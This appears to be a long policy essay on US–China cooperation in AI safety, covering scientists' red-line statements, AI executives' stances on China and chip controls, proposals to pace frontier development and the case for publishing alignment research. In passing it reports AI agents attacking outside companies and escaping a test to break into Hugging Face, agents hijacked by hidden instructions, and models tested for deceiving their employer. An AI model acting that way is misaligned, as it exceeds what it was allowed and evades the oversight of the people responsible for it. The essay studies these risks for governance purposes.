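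Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest of any laboratory to doing what the scientists asked. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement. A year later, the laboratory published a framework covering self-replication, deception, hacking and biological weapons, which the Beijing red lines also cover. Concordia AI reports that the laboratory then tested 18 models against those limits. Two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, so the statement plausibly had some influence on this work. But American companies had published similar safety policies before the Venice statement, and its signatories said they were building on those policies.

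Chinese companies also revised their voluntary safety commitments in July 2025, adding a promise to exchange best practices with others around the world for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. According to Concordia, the companies' disclosures about carrying out the commitments are still fairly general.

China's foreign ministry backed discussions on a UN institution to govern AI in the same month as the Oxford meeting, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Beijing may therefore have needed little persuasion to use the scientists' language, and the agreement between Chinese policy and the later statements is weak evidence that the scientists changed that policy.

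Other requests have made less progress:

- **Spending.** Investment in making AI more capable still outpaces safety efforts, Casper and Mindermann write, nearly three years after the Oxford group asked for a third of research budgets.
- **An international body.** The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work two months after Venice and resembles the body its signatories wanted. But governments had already planned it at Seoul, and China is not a member.
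- **Research networks.** Two signatories, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, launched AIR Net (2025), an international research network on AI development and governance. It partly answers the call for closer scientific ties, though it came from the scientists themselves and not from a government.
- **Red lines.** In September 2025 some 200 people, including employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Baidu, asked governments to set red lines by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The limits that Washington and Beijing have discussed since 2024, on nuclear weapons and military decisions, are not among the five from Beijing.

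AI systems have moved closer to the scientists' red line on cyberattacks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's report that someone misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks in 2025. As DailyAI had suspected, developers might cross the line before any government enforces it.

### The missing voices and the organizers' replies

Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek signed the first four IDAIS statements. Two CAICT employees signed in Shanghai, but no one signed for the American safety institute or its successor, CAISI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed. A statement from this group can therefore reach Chinese officials more easily than American ones.

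The reported meetings with senior officials have also been mainly on the Chinese side. After agreeing on the red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Enthusiasm at a private meeting doesn't commit an official to anything. The scientists met senior Chinese officials again in Shanghai, and around the same time Hinton separately met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo. In Venice the group presented its statement to policymakers, but the organizers' summary names no serving American official among them.

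Futurism found the Venice statement rather vague about the exact risks. In Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who signed in Beijing, describes a remarkable degree of agreement there. But people who attend a meeting on extreme AI risks probably worry about those risks already. Their agreement shows that Chinese and Western experts can reach the same conclusions, but it is much weaker evidence of what either government would accept.

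*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) sets out the organizers' aims: to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare the ground for cooperation. The organizers have never claimed the power to make commitments for a state. Fynn Heide, who now runs the Safe AI Forum, the American nonprofit behind the meetings, had already considered the limits of such meetings. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, drew on research into earlier unofficial diplomacy and called these meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks.

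Supporters also cite the Cold War as a precedent. The Beijing signatories said that coordination between scientists, as well as between governments, had helped avert nuclear catastrophe. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Venice statement to the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which eminent scientists warned of the danger of nuclear war. Those scientists could not bind governments either, but later arms control agreements also depended on states being able to check each other's weapons.

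The Venice group's answer to distrust was to develop such checks for AI. Dong, writing from Tsinghua, takes up the idea in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, proposing that Chinese, American and other scientists work out together which abilities to test and how to test them without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong accepts that verification cannot remove all the politics, because someone still has to choose the red lines and supply the test data. Scientists can begin some of this work without their governments' permission, but they would need access to the leading models to find out whether the checks work.

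## What have the heads of the AI companies said and done?

The leading American AI companies control the models that scientists would need for such tests and much of the unpublished knowledge about aligning them. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked Chinese researchers to help with alignment. He and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, have since argued that democracies should lead in AI, and by late 2026 both also wanted limits on how fast it advances. Amodei wants the US government to keep its chip controls while coordinating with China on safety. Their companies publish a lot of safety research that anyone in China can read, but neither man has publicly offered to share unpublished methods with Chinese developers.

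### Altman's appeal in Beijing

Altman spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit. He said that China had some of the world's best AI talent and that solving alignment would take the best minds from everywhere, so he hoped Chinese researchers would make great contributions. He also said researchers who discover safety problems should share what they learn while protecting intellectual property. The exception for intellectual property could cover most of what a company knows about training its models.

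A year later Altman put more weight on competition. In a Washington Post article in July 2024, he argued that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI and called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries. He wanted stronger security at American laboratories and clearer rules on chip exports. He also wrote that setting international norms for AI would require continuing dialogue with China. That month, OpenAI began blocking developers in China from connecting to its models.

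Altman has been less committed to chip controls than Amodei. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Altman said his instinct was that the controls didn't work, because China could build its own chip factories or find other ways around them.

Other technology executives presented China mainly as an opponent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper ad that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Wang told the new president that America must win "the AI War". Wang joined Meta later that year to lead its work on superintelligence.

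In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposed that "frontier labs", the developers of the most advanced models, share safety research and what they learn about new risks. The term could include DeepSeek or Alibaba, but the proposal named no Chinese company.

### Amodei's case for chip controls

Amodei has consistently defended the export controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, he wrote that this made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In February he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that worrying about an AI race did not really conflict with supporting the controls. Anthropic also asked the organizers of the next AI summit that month to make democracies' need to keep their lead a central issue.

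His colleagues made the same case to Congress. In June 2025 Jack Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, urged lawmakers to close the loopholes through which Chinese companies obtained advanced chips. In December Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had led the American delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks and now worked for Anthropic, testified before a Senate committee. He said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control in the competition with China. He also said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted quickly or decisively enough to protect America's lead.

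Chhabra also described a restriction that Anthropic had placed on its own sales in September 2025. The company, which already refused to serve customers in China, began refusing companies anywhere that were majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra said no other leading developer had gone so far. When Anthropic announced the rule, it argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could use its model, Claude, to improve competing models.

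The rule also affects safety work. For example, a Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore can't buy access to test Claude's safeguards.

In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). In a policy paper that year on how the US–China competition might look in 2028, Anthropic advised Washington not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

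### A coalition first, then coordination with China

Five months after Davos, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety standards, and their regulators would teach each other how to measure and reduce AI's risks. Countries with other political systems could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join, but China could not qualify without large political changes.

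The essay therefore supports sharing safety practices with allies much more clearly than with China. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the coalition and its tighter chip controls as central to Amodei's international proposals. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that one bloc alone can't govern risks as large as those he describes, and calls for a UN process on verification. The objection is strongest for the biological and cyber risks that Amodei emphasizes, since an attack with a model built outside the coalition could harm people inside it.

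By September Amodei was ready to include Beijing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
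2. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has since started working with outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for agreeing on the incident channel with Beijing. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In June, however, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way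 to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two positions are consistent only if the June call was for the ability to pause in an emergency.

Amodei is the clearest example of a company head who backs both chip controls and safety cooperation. He reconciles the two by arguing that if the United States is well ahead, it can give up some of its lead to work on safety without being overtaken. On this view, chip controls give the United States time to develop AI more slowly, and talks with China address dangers that a lead can't remove.

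The argument works well for warnings about incidents, since Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for them while American chip controls remained in force. Coordinated pacing is a harder case, because China would have to slow down from second place while the United States kept it short of chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Chinese officials raised technology restrictions at Geneva in 2024, so they are unlikely to accept that the controls are unrelated to safety talks.

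### What the employees asked for

At the end of July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers also pressed for limits in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which later passed 1,300 signatures. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

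The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow down, because each company and each country is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed on other questions.

The letter names no country except the United States, but an international effort of this kind would have little effect without China. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that the United States and China were probably all that was needed to begin with. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted the companies to be more open at home first, and then wanted work on international coordination that countries could verify. Both comments appear in a long account by Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which also breaks down most of the early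 signatures:

| Company | Signatures | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Even at Anthropic, only about one in ten employees had signed, but they included Amodei, Clark and several other co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI was missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said he had talked to the White House about the need to slow AI.

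Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, presented the letter as a request for Washington's help. The signatories needed it partly because competition law limits what rival companies can agree to do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the obstacles.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the race toward superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. The request is also a narrow proposal for sharing research. The "technical tools" would probably include verification methods, which both countries would have to trust, but the signatories did not ask for alignment methods to be shared.

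Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on September 8, saying that the United States couldn't stop "because the Chinese won't pause". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, interprets this as leaving room for a different answer if China agreed to cooperate. The report also cites Reuters on an American idea that would have involved companies directly, with Chinese and American laboratories policing themselves and sharing information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The announcements from the September summit do not mention this idea.

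### A common measure for limits

OpenAI and Anthropic then began publicly discussing how such limits might work. Pachocki had written in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same month, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. It expected models from around the world, including open ones, to approach its own in ability.

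In November Pachocki suggested perplexity as a common measure, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability it gives to the correct next piece. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, which is better. Developers usually track the logarithm of this number, called loss.

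Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He also published OpenAI's own loss figures, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but says the need for shared safety measures is urgent enough to outweigh that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Those competitors include Chinese companies, so OpenAI accepted a small commercial disadvantage to share a measurement with everyone.

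On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair unless someone other than the developer decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

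Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. But loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. Kaplan argued that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

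One advantage of using loss in an agreement with China is that a company can report it without revealing its training method, and outsiders can measure it themselves when a Chinese developer releases the raw pretrained version of a model. Chinese researchers can't check the American figures in the same way, so they would have to trust the companies or an outside evaluator. All participants would also have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained how it would bring Chinese companies into the arrangement. A limit that only American companies observed would shrink the lead that Amodei wants to preserve.

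Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He also observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A Chinese official could add that the proposal would protect an American company's position.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported international safety standards but has said less than Amodei about how to deal with China. In July 2026 he published a plan for regulating the most advanced AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found its recommendations remarkably similar to Altman's and Amodei's. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, both praised the plan. Their support for regulation does not show that any of them wants to share technical work with Chinese laboratories.

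In a July 2024 essay defending open-weight models, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could easily steal files that fit on a thumb drive. Secrecy, he wrote, would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He was writing about models in general, but his argument applies more easily to safety methods, which are often short enough to describe in a paper. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

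### Chinese laboratory heads

Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, has gone further than most Chinese executives in supporting shared safety work. He signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 developers that signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so American companies need a license to send it controlled technology. This makes Zhipu one of the hardest Chinese developers for American companies to work with privately.

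Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in a 2024 interview that his company lost nothing by releasing its models and publishing papers, and that American chip restrictions were a bigger problem for it than money. He was talking about AI research in general and made no proposal on safety.

Chinese state media have been less friendly to the American companies' safety proposals. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster singled out Anthropic and said Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. Anthropic's use of outside evaluators meets part of that demand, though the company chose them itself.

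### What the companies publish, and what they keep

Amodei's strategy for improving safety across the industry depends on publishing research. In his November essay, he explains that other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once they are public. He makes no exception for Chinese companies, and one would be hard to enforce for a paper on the open internet.

| Type of work | Examples anyone can use | What companies usually keep |
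|---|---|---|
| Alignment | OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback; Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave | Full training data and the details of current training |
| Interpretability | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope; Anthropic's circuit-tracing code | The parameters of the leading closed models |
| Evaluation | OpenAI's Evals software; Anthropic's Petri | Dangerous test questions and some prompting techniques |
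| Risk management | The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Parts of the evidence behind their risk judgments |
| Pace of development | OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves | The technical advances behind the curves |

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another. The first model plays out scenarios with the second, for example by giving it a chance to deceive its employer, and a third model scores the transcripts for worrying behavior. A Chinese developer can run Petri on its own models without contacting Anthropic. Gemma Scope helps researchers identify patterns of activity inside Google's Gemma models. It is useful to outsiders because Google also lets people download the models.

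The risk frameworks also cover how companies test for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one possible test in which novices attempt a simulated version of key steps in a biological attack, with and without help from a model, and testers measure how much the model improves their success. A Chinese company could copy the test's design from the public description without seeing the biological material.

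In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of that research AI carries out, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor these figures. Similar reporting would be useful in an agreement with China, although a government would probably want evaluators it had helped to choose.

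Companies give both commercial and safety reasons for withholding some of their research. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Anthropic said the same year that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Neither company gave China as the reason, and both withhold the material from American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

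Safety information can also have commercial value, so a company's reasons for withholding it can be hard to separate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, but showed users only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI said that reading the full text might help it detect a model trying to manipulate people. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the text, which rivals could use to train their own models. Independent safety researchers in the United States and China could not see the full reasoning either.

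## Should alignment research be published even if China gives nothing back?

American companies already publish some of their alignment research, and anyone in China can read it. Shortly before the September 2026 talks in New York, the Center for American Progress proposed making publication the policy of both governments. The proposal, by Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, called for Washington and Beijing to declare research on alignment and model control an "existentially important public good", much as the IDAIS scientists had described AI safety in Venice in 2024, and then commit to publishing their latest work in both fields. Model control means keeping an AI system within limits even if it has goals its developers did not intend, for example by having a second model watch its actions and stop it.

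The two governments set up an incident channel that month, which was also on the think tank's list, but they did not promise to publish research. Conner and his colleagues had thought that if China did not publish, the United States might still want to share some safety practices with the whole world, because Chinese models would then be less likely to escape control.

The strongest case for open sharing is that it benefits the United States whatever China does, and so doesn't depend on Chinese good faith. Critics' objection that nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement with Beijing doesn't apply, because such a policy needs no enforcement.

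### What the proposal leaves out

The Center for American Progress limits its proposal to alignment and model control. It warns that Beijing has a long record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property, and says American laboratories have every right to guard their proprietary technology.

RLHF is one hard case, because it is an alignment method but the details of how a company applies it are among its trade secrets. The proposal includes no test for deciding such cases and no explanation of how either government would get private companies to publish.

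The think tank also wanted American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and to take the Chinese delegation's questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research center at Georgetown University, had argued that honestly showing China what Americans were observing could do a lot to influence it. Sharing facts about one failure with one government would be a narrower disclosure than publishing a method for everyone.

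### The argument in three claims

The case for publishing without a Chinese commitment depends on these claims:

1. A powerful Chinese model that its developers can't control could hurt people in the United States.
2. Better alignment and control do not give a country or a company a lasting advantage, so publishing them gives little away.
3. Chinese developers may build the published methods into their models, including open-weight models that Americans use.

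### Could a Chinese failure hurt Americans?

OpenAI's agent reached another company's systems from inside a test, and an agent that can do that can also attack computers in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of their new models after the July incidents, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

But those models were American, as are the most capable systems, so a serious loss of control may be more likely to start in the United States. If so, helping Chinese developers would address the smaller danger. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing sees the risk this way too, and worries more about an American laboratory rushing out a new model than about any Chinese one.

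But the danger from Chinese models will probably grow. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, Washington can't indefinitely stop China from acquiring more computing power. Ten times the computing power also brings much less than ten times the performance, so the United States can't rely on bigger data centers to stay far ahead. If the gap of six to twelve months that Americans estimated in the spring holds, then by mid-2027 a Chinese company could have a model as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

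The claim holds for failures of this severity. It gives Washington no reason to care whether a Chinese shopping assistant misleads its customers.

### How long would an advantage last?

The Center for American Progress offers no evidence that alignment gives no long-term advantage. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, so secrecy may only delay them. But it argues that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up sharply.

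Keeping an American method secret would preserve the American advantage until Chinese researchers rediscovered it, but Chinese models would be less safe in the meantime. If rediscovery would take eight months, and AI is advancing so quickly that a lead of that length matters, then eight months of weaker safeguards matter too.

Whether to publish a method depends on how much safer and how much more capable it makes a model. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

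Sheehan's example is hard to apply because there is no common scale for safety and capability, and a developer may learn how much a method increases capability only after trying it on several models. He favors limited exchanges, in which officials can move to broader topics when the details become too sensitive, whereas researchers can't take back a published paper.

### Would Chinese developers use the methods?

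Americans would benefit directly from safer Chinese models because many Americans use them. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* quotes a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who saw an "80% chance" that American startups were using a Chinese open-source model. That figure is an investor's impression, not a survey result. The US government exempts Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished framework for reviewing advanced AI, according to the Center for American Progress. These models therefore reach American users with fewer checks than the leading American models.

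In 2025, CAISI found that hidden instructions easily hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models. Better methods might fix this weakness, but American companies were already publishing a lot of safety research by then. Either DeepSeek had not adopted the relevant methods, or the published papers left out details it needed.

A better method of training refusals could protect an ordinary user whose agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions, since that user has no reason to remove the safeguards. It would not stop a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

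Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more optimistic about adoption. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that if one country solves alignment and shares the solution, others will probably use it because no state wants to lose control of its own AI. But they also write that very powerful AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, and that developers who ignore safety may build it first. A developer in a hurry would probably adopt a shared solution only if it required little time or computing power.

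The hope that Chinese companies will adopt American methods is also hard to reconcile with the claim that publishing gives little away. Companies are quickest to adopt methods that improve their products, as RLHF does, and those methods are also valuable to competitors. Publishing a method with no commercial benefit helps competitors less, but companies may ignore it. Chinese regulators could change that, since they already require developers to register and test many models.

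### If alignment helps a product sell or a weapon work

When a published method helps sell a product, the company that paid for the research bears most of the cost of sharing it. Its American competitors can use the method as easily as its Chinese ones, so the United States as a whole loses less than the company does. A government that wanted the method published might have to fund the research.

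Weapons are a harder problem, because an aligned system does what its developers want, and those developers may work for the Chinese military. RAND points out that RLHF can train a model either to follow Communist Party ideology or to support freedom and equality.

It also compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If AI becomes more reliable, China's armed forces may use it in more dangerous roles, which would make their weapons more effective. Commanders might also trust a system that was only slightly safer, and its next failure could start a crisis.

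For example, if a method cuts a weapon's rate of serious failures by a quarter, the number of failures still rises if the military increases its use of the weapon by more than a third. If the method doesn't change how often the military uses the weapon, there are fewer failures, but the weapon also does more of what its commanders want.

Publication is therefore easiest to defend for methods that prevent failures neither government wants, such as an agent escaping its test environment, and hardest for methods that mainly make a weapon follow orders. Bucknall and colleagues add that a project's potential to greatly advance dangerous capabilities may be a reason not to do it at all, even without a foreign partner.

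### How the United States helped the Soviet Union lock its weapons

Both supporters and opponents of sharing cite a Cold War precedent, the permissive action link. This coded lock is meant to prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right code, even if terrorists steal the weapon or an officer decides to use it without orders. The locks' inner workings are still mostly secret.

American officials were especially concerned about weapons they had stationed in allied countries. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made locks for nuclear weapons in NATO countries one of the government's most urgent projects.

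The United States also helped the Soviet Union with the technology in the early 1960s. Later accounts differ on what that help consisted of. Bucknall and colleagues refer to basic designs, Rendall and colleagues to information, and RAND to technology. The difference matters for AI because explaining how a lock works is more like publishing a paper, while supplying a working lock is more like handing over a company's code.

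An accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from locks on Soviet nuclear weapons even if Moscow gave nothing in return.

### Why China and Pakistan did not get the locks

China later asked for the same help with permissive action links. In 1982, Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He went as a private citizen, and his hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home rock samples, which Los Alamos analyzed. Agnew said he told them very little about American weapons, but he passed on their request for help with the links. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did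 not allow it. Agnew thought this was very shortsighted.

The legal reason was weaker for China than for most countries. The treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear power under it because it had tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States had helped the Soviet Union before the treaty existed.

The Clinton administration considered sharing the locks with China in the early 1990s and also decided against it. This time officials feared that China would learn too much about American weapons from the technology, according to a New York Times article quoted in Lewis's *No PALs For Paks* (2007).

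RAND blames the failure to share with China partly on a lack of earlier contact between experts. That may explain the refusal in the 1980s, but it explains the 1990s less well, because Los Alamos had received Chinese scientists since 1978. Its visitors in 1988 included Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb.

American laboratories did share other nuclear safety methods with China. From 1984 they taught Chinese specialists how to measure and track nuclear material. By July 1994 five of these specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and the methods were first applied at two Chinese nuclear power plants. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, says such contacts helped modernize nuclear security in China. He took part in the exchanges, so he has a reason to present them favorably.

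China gave a lot in return. American visitors learned about the geology and depth of its nuclear test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Three of the five Americans who visited the Lop Nur test site in 1990 had links to foreign intelligence analysis. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Department of Energy refused.

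American officials debated sharing the locks with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Many nuclear experts in the US government favored sharing because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that this would break the treaty and American law. Some also feared revealing too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch" that could disable their warheads.

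RAND describes another American concern, that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons closer to launch readiness if it had better control over them. This is a version of the seatbelt argument, and it was a reason against sharing.

Lewis also recalls a friend suggesting in 1999 that Washington declassify basic information about the locks. This is the nuclear proposal most similar to publishing alignment research, since any country could have used the information without a formal transfer.

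### Where the comparison with software fails

A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, although it may make a government more willing to keep the bomb ready. Many alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), change how a model behaves and make it more useful. The Soviet case therefore supports sharing a method of containing an AI agent better than it supports sharing RLHF.

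American officials also had a working device to describe. No laboratory has an equivalent for AI, and Sheehan notes that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. Laboratories can publish only partial solutions, which a Chinese developer might trust too much.

The United States could also help Moscow and refuse Islamabad. A paper on the open internet reaches every government, as well as criminals.

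In other respects, software is easier to share. Officials feared that the locks would reveal how American warheads worked, but a company can explain an alignment method without releasing its model's parameters. Chinese engineers can also read published code and rewrite it before they use it, which makes a hidden kill switch less of a worry. Publication also doesn't require anyone to visit a laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation can give a rival opportunities to do harm, and the American visits to Lop Nur show how much a visitor can learn.

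### Who supports publishing without a deal?

Rendall and colleagues defend unilateral sharing most directly. They believe it would make other countries' AI safer and signal that the United States wants to avoid a race. The signal might be weak, because American companies already publish safety research. A government commitment to publish methods that companies now keep private would be more convincing, since the United States would be giving something up.

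Rendall and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, set out in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Like Amodei, he wanted the United States to build a lead and use part of it to work on alignment. The lead would also let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anyone who accepts this plan has reason to oppose publishing alignment methods that also help China catch up. Rendall and colleagues object that China might not stay passive while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington might not use its lead for safety.

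RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss subjects such as risk-management procedures. It was considering direct engagement, not open publication, but its concern about strengthening Chinese AI applies to both. Sheehan takes a middle position. He wants each country to improve safety for its own reasons, whatever the other does, with some technical exchange to help both. He would not let China trade safety measures for looser chip controls, and would end the talks if such a trade was all Chinese officials wanted.

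### Does China give nothing back?

Chinese researchers now publish valuable safety research, though the debate over one-sided publication can suggest otherwise. A September column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Sheehan expects that future breakthroughs in testing and safety may come from China as easily as from the United States.

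The number of papers doesn't show how useful they are, or whether the companies that train China's best models are publishing their own methods.

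## What is the case for withholding safety research from China?

People who want to withhold safety research from China argue that much of this research also makes AI more powerful, and that China could use that power against the United States. RAND published a careful version of this argument on January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. RAND worried about sharing technical research, where it considered the United States clearly ahead. It did not oppose contact with Chinese safety experts, and thought the United States could learn from China's rules on reporting incidents.

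RAND describes three ways safety research can strengthen a rival. A method may work equally well for any purpose, a safety test may also serve as training material, or a discovery about how models work may lead to better designs.

### Human feedback serves any values

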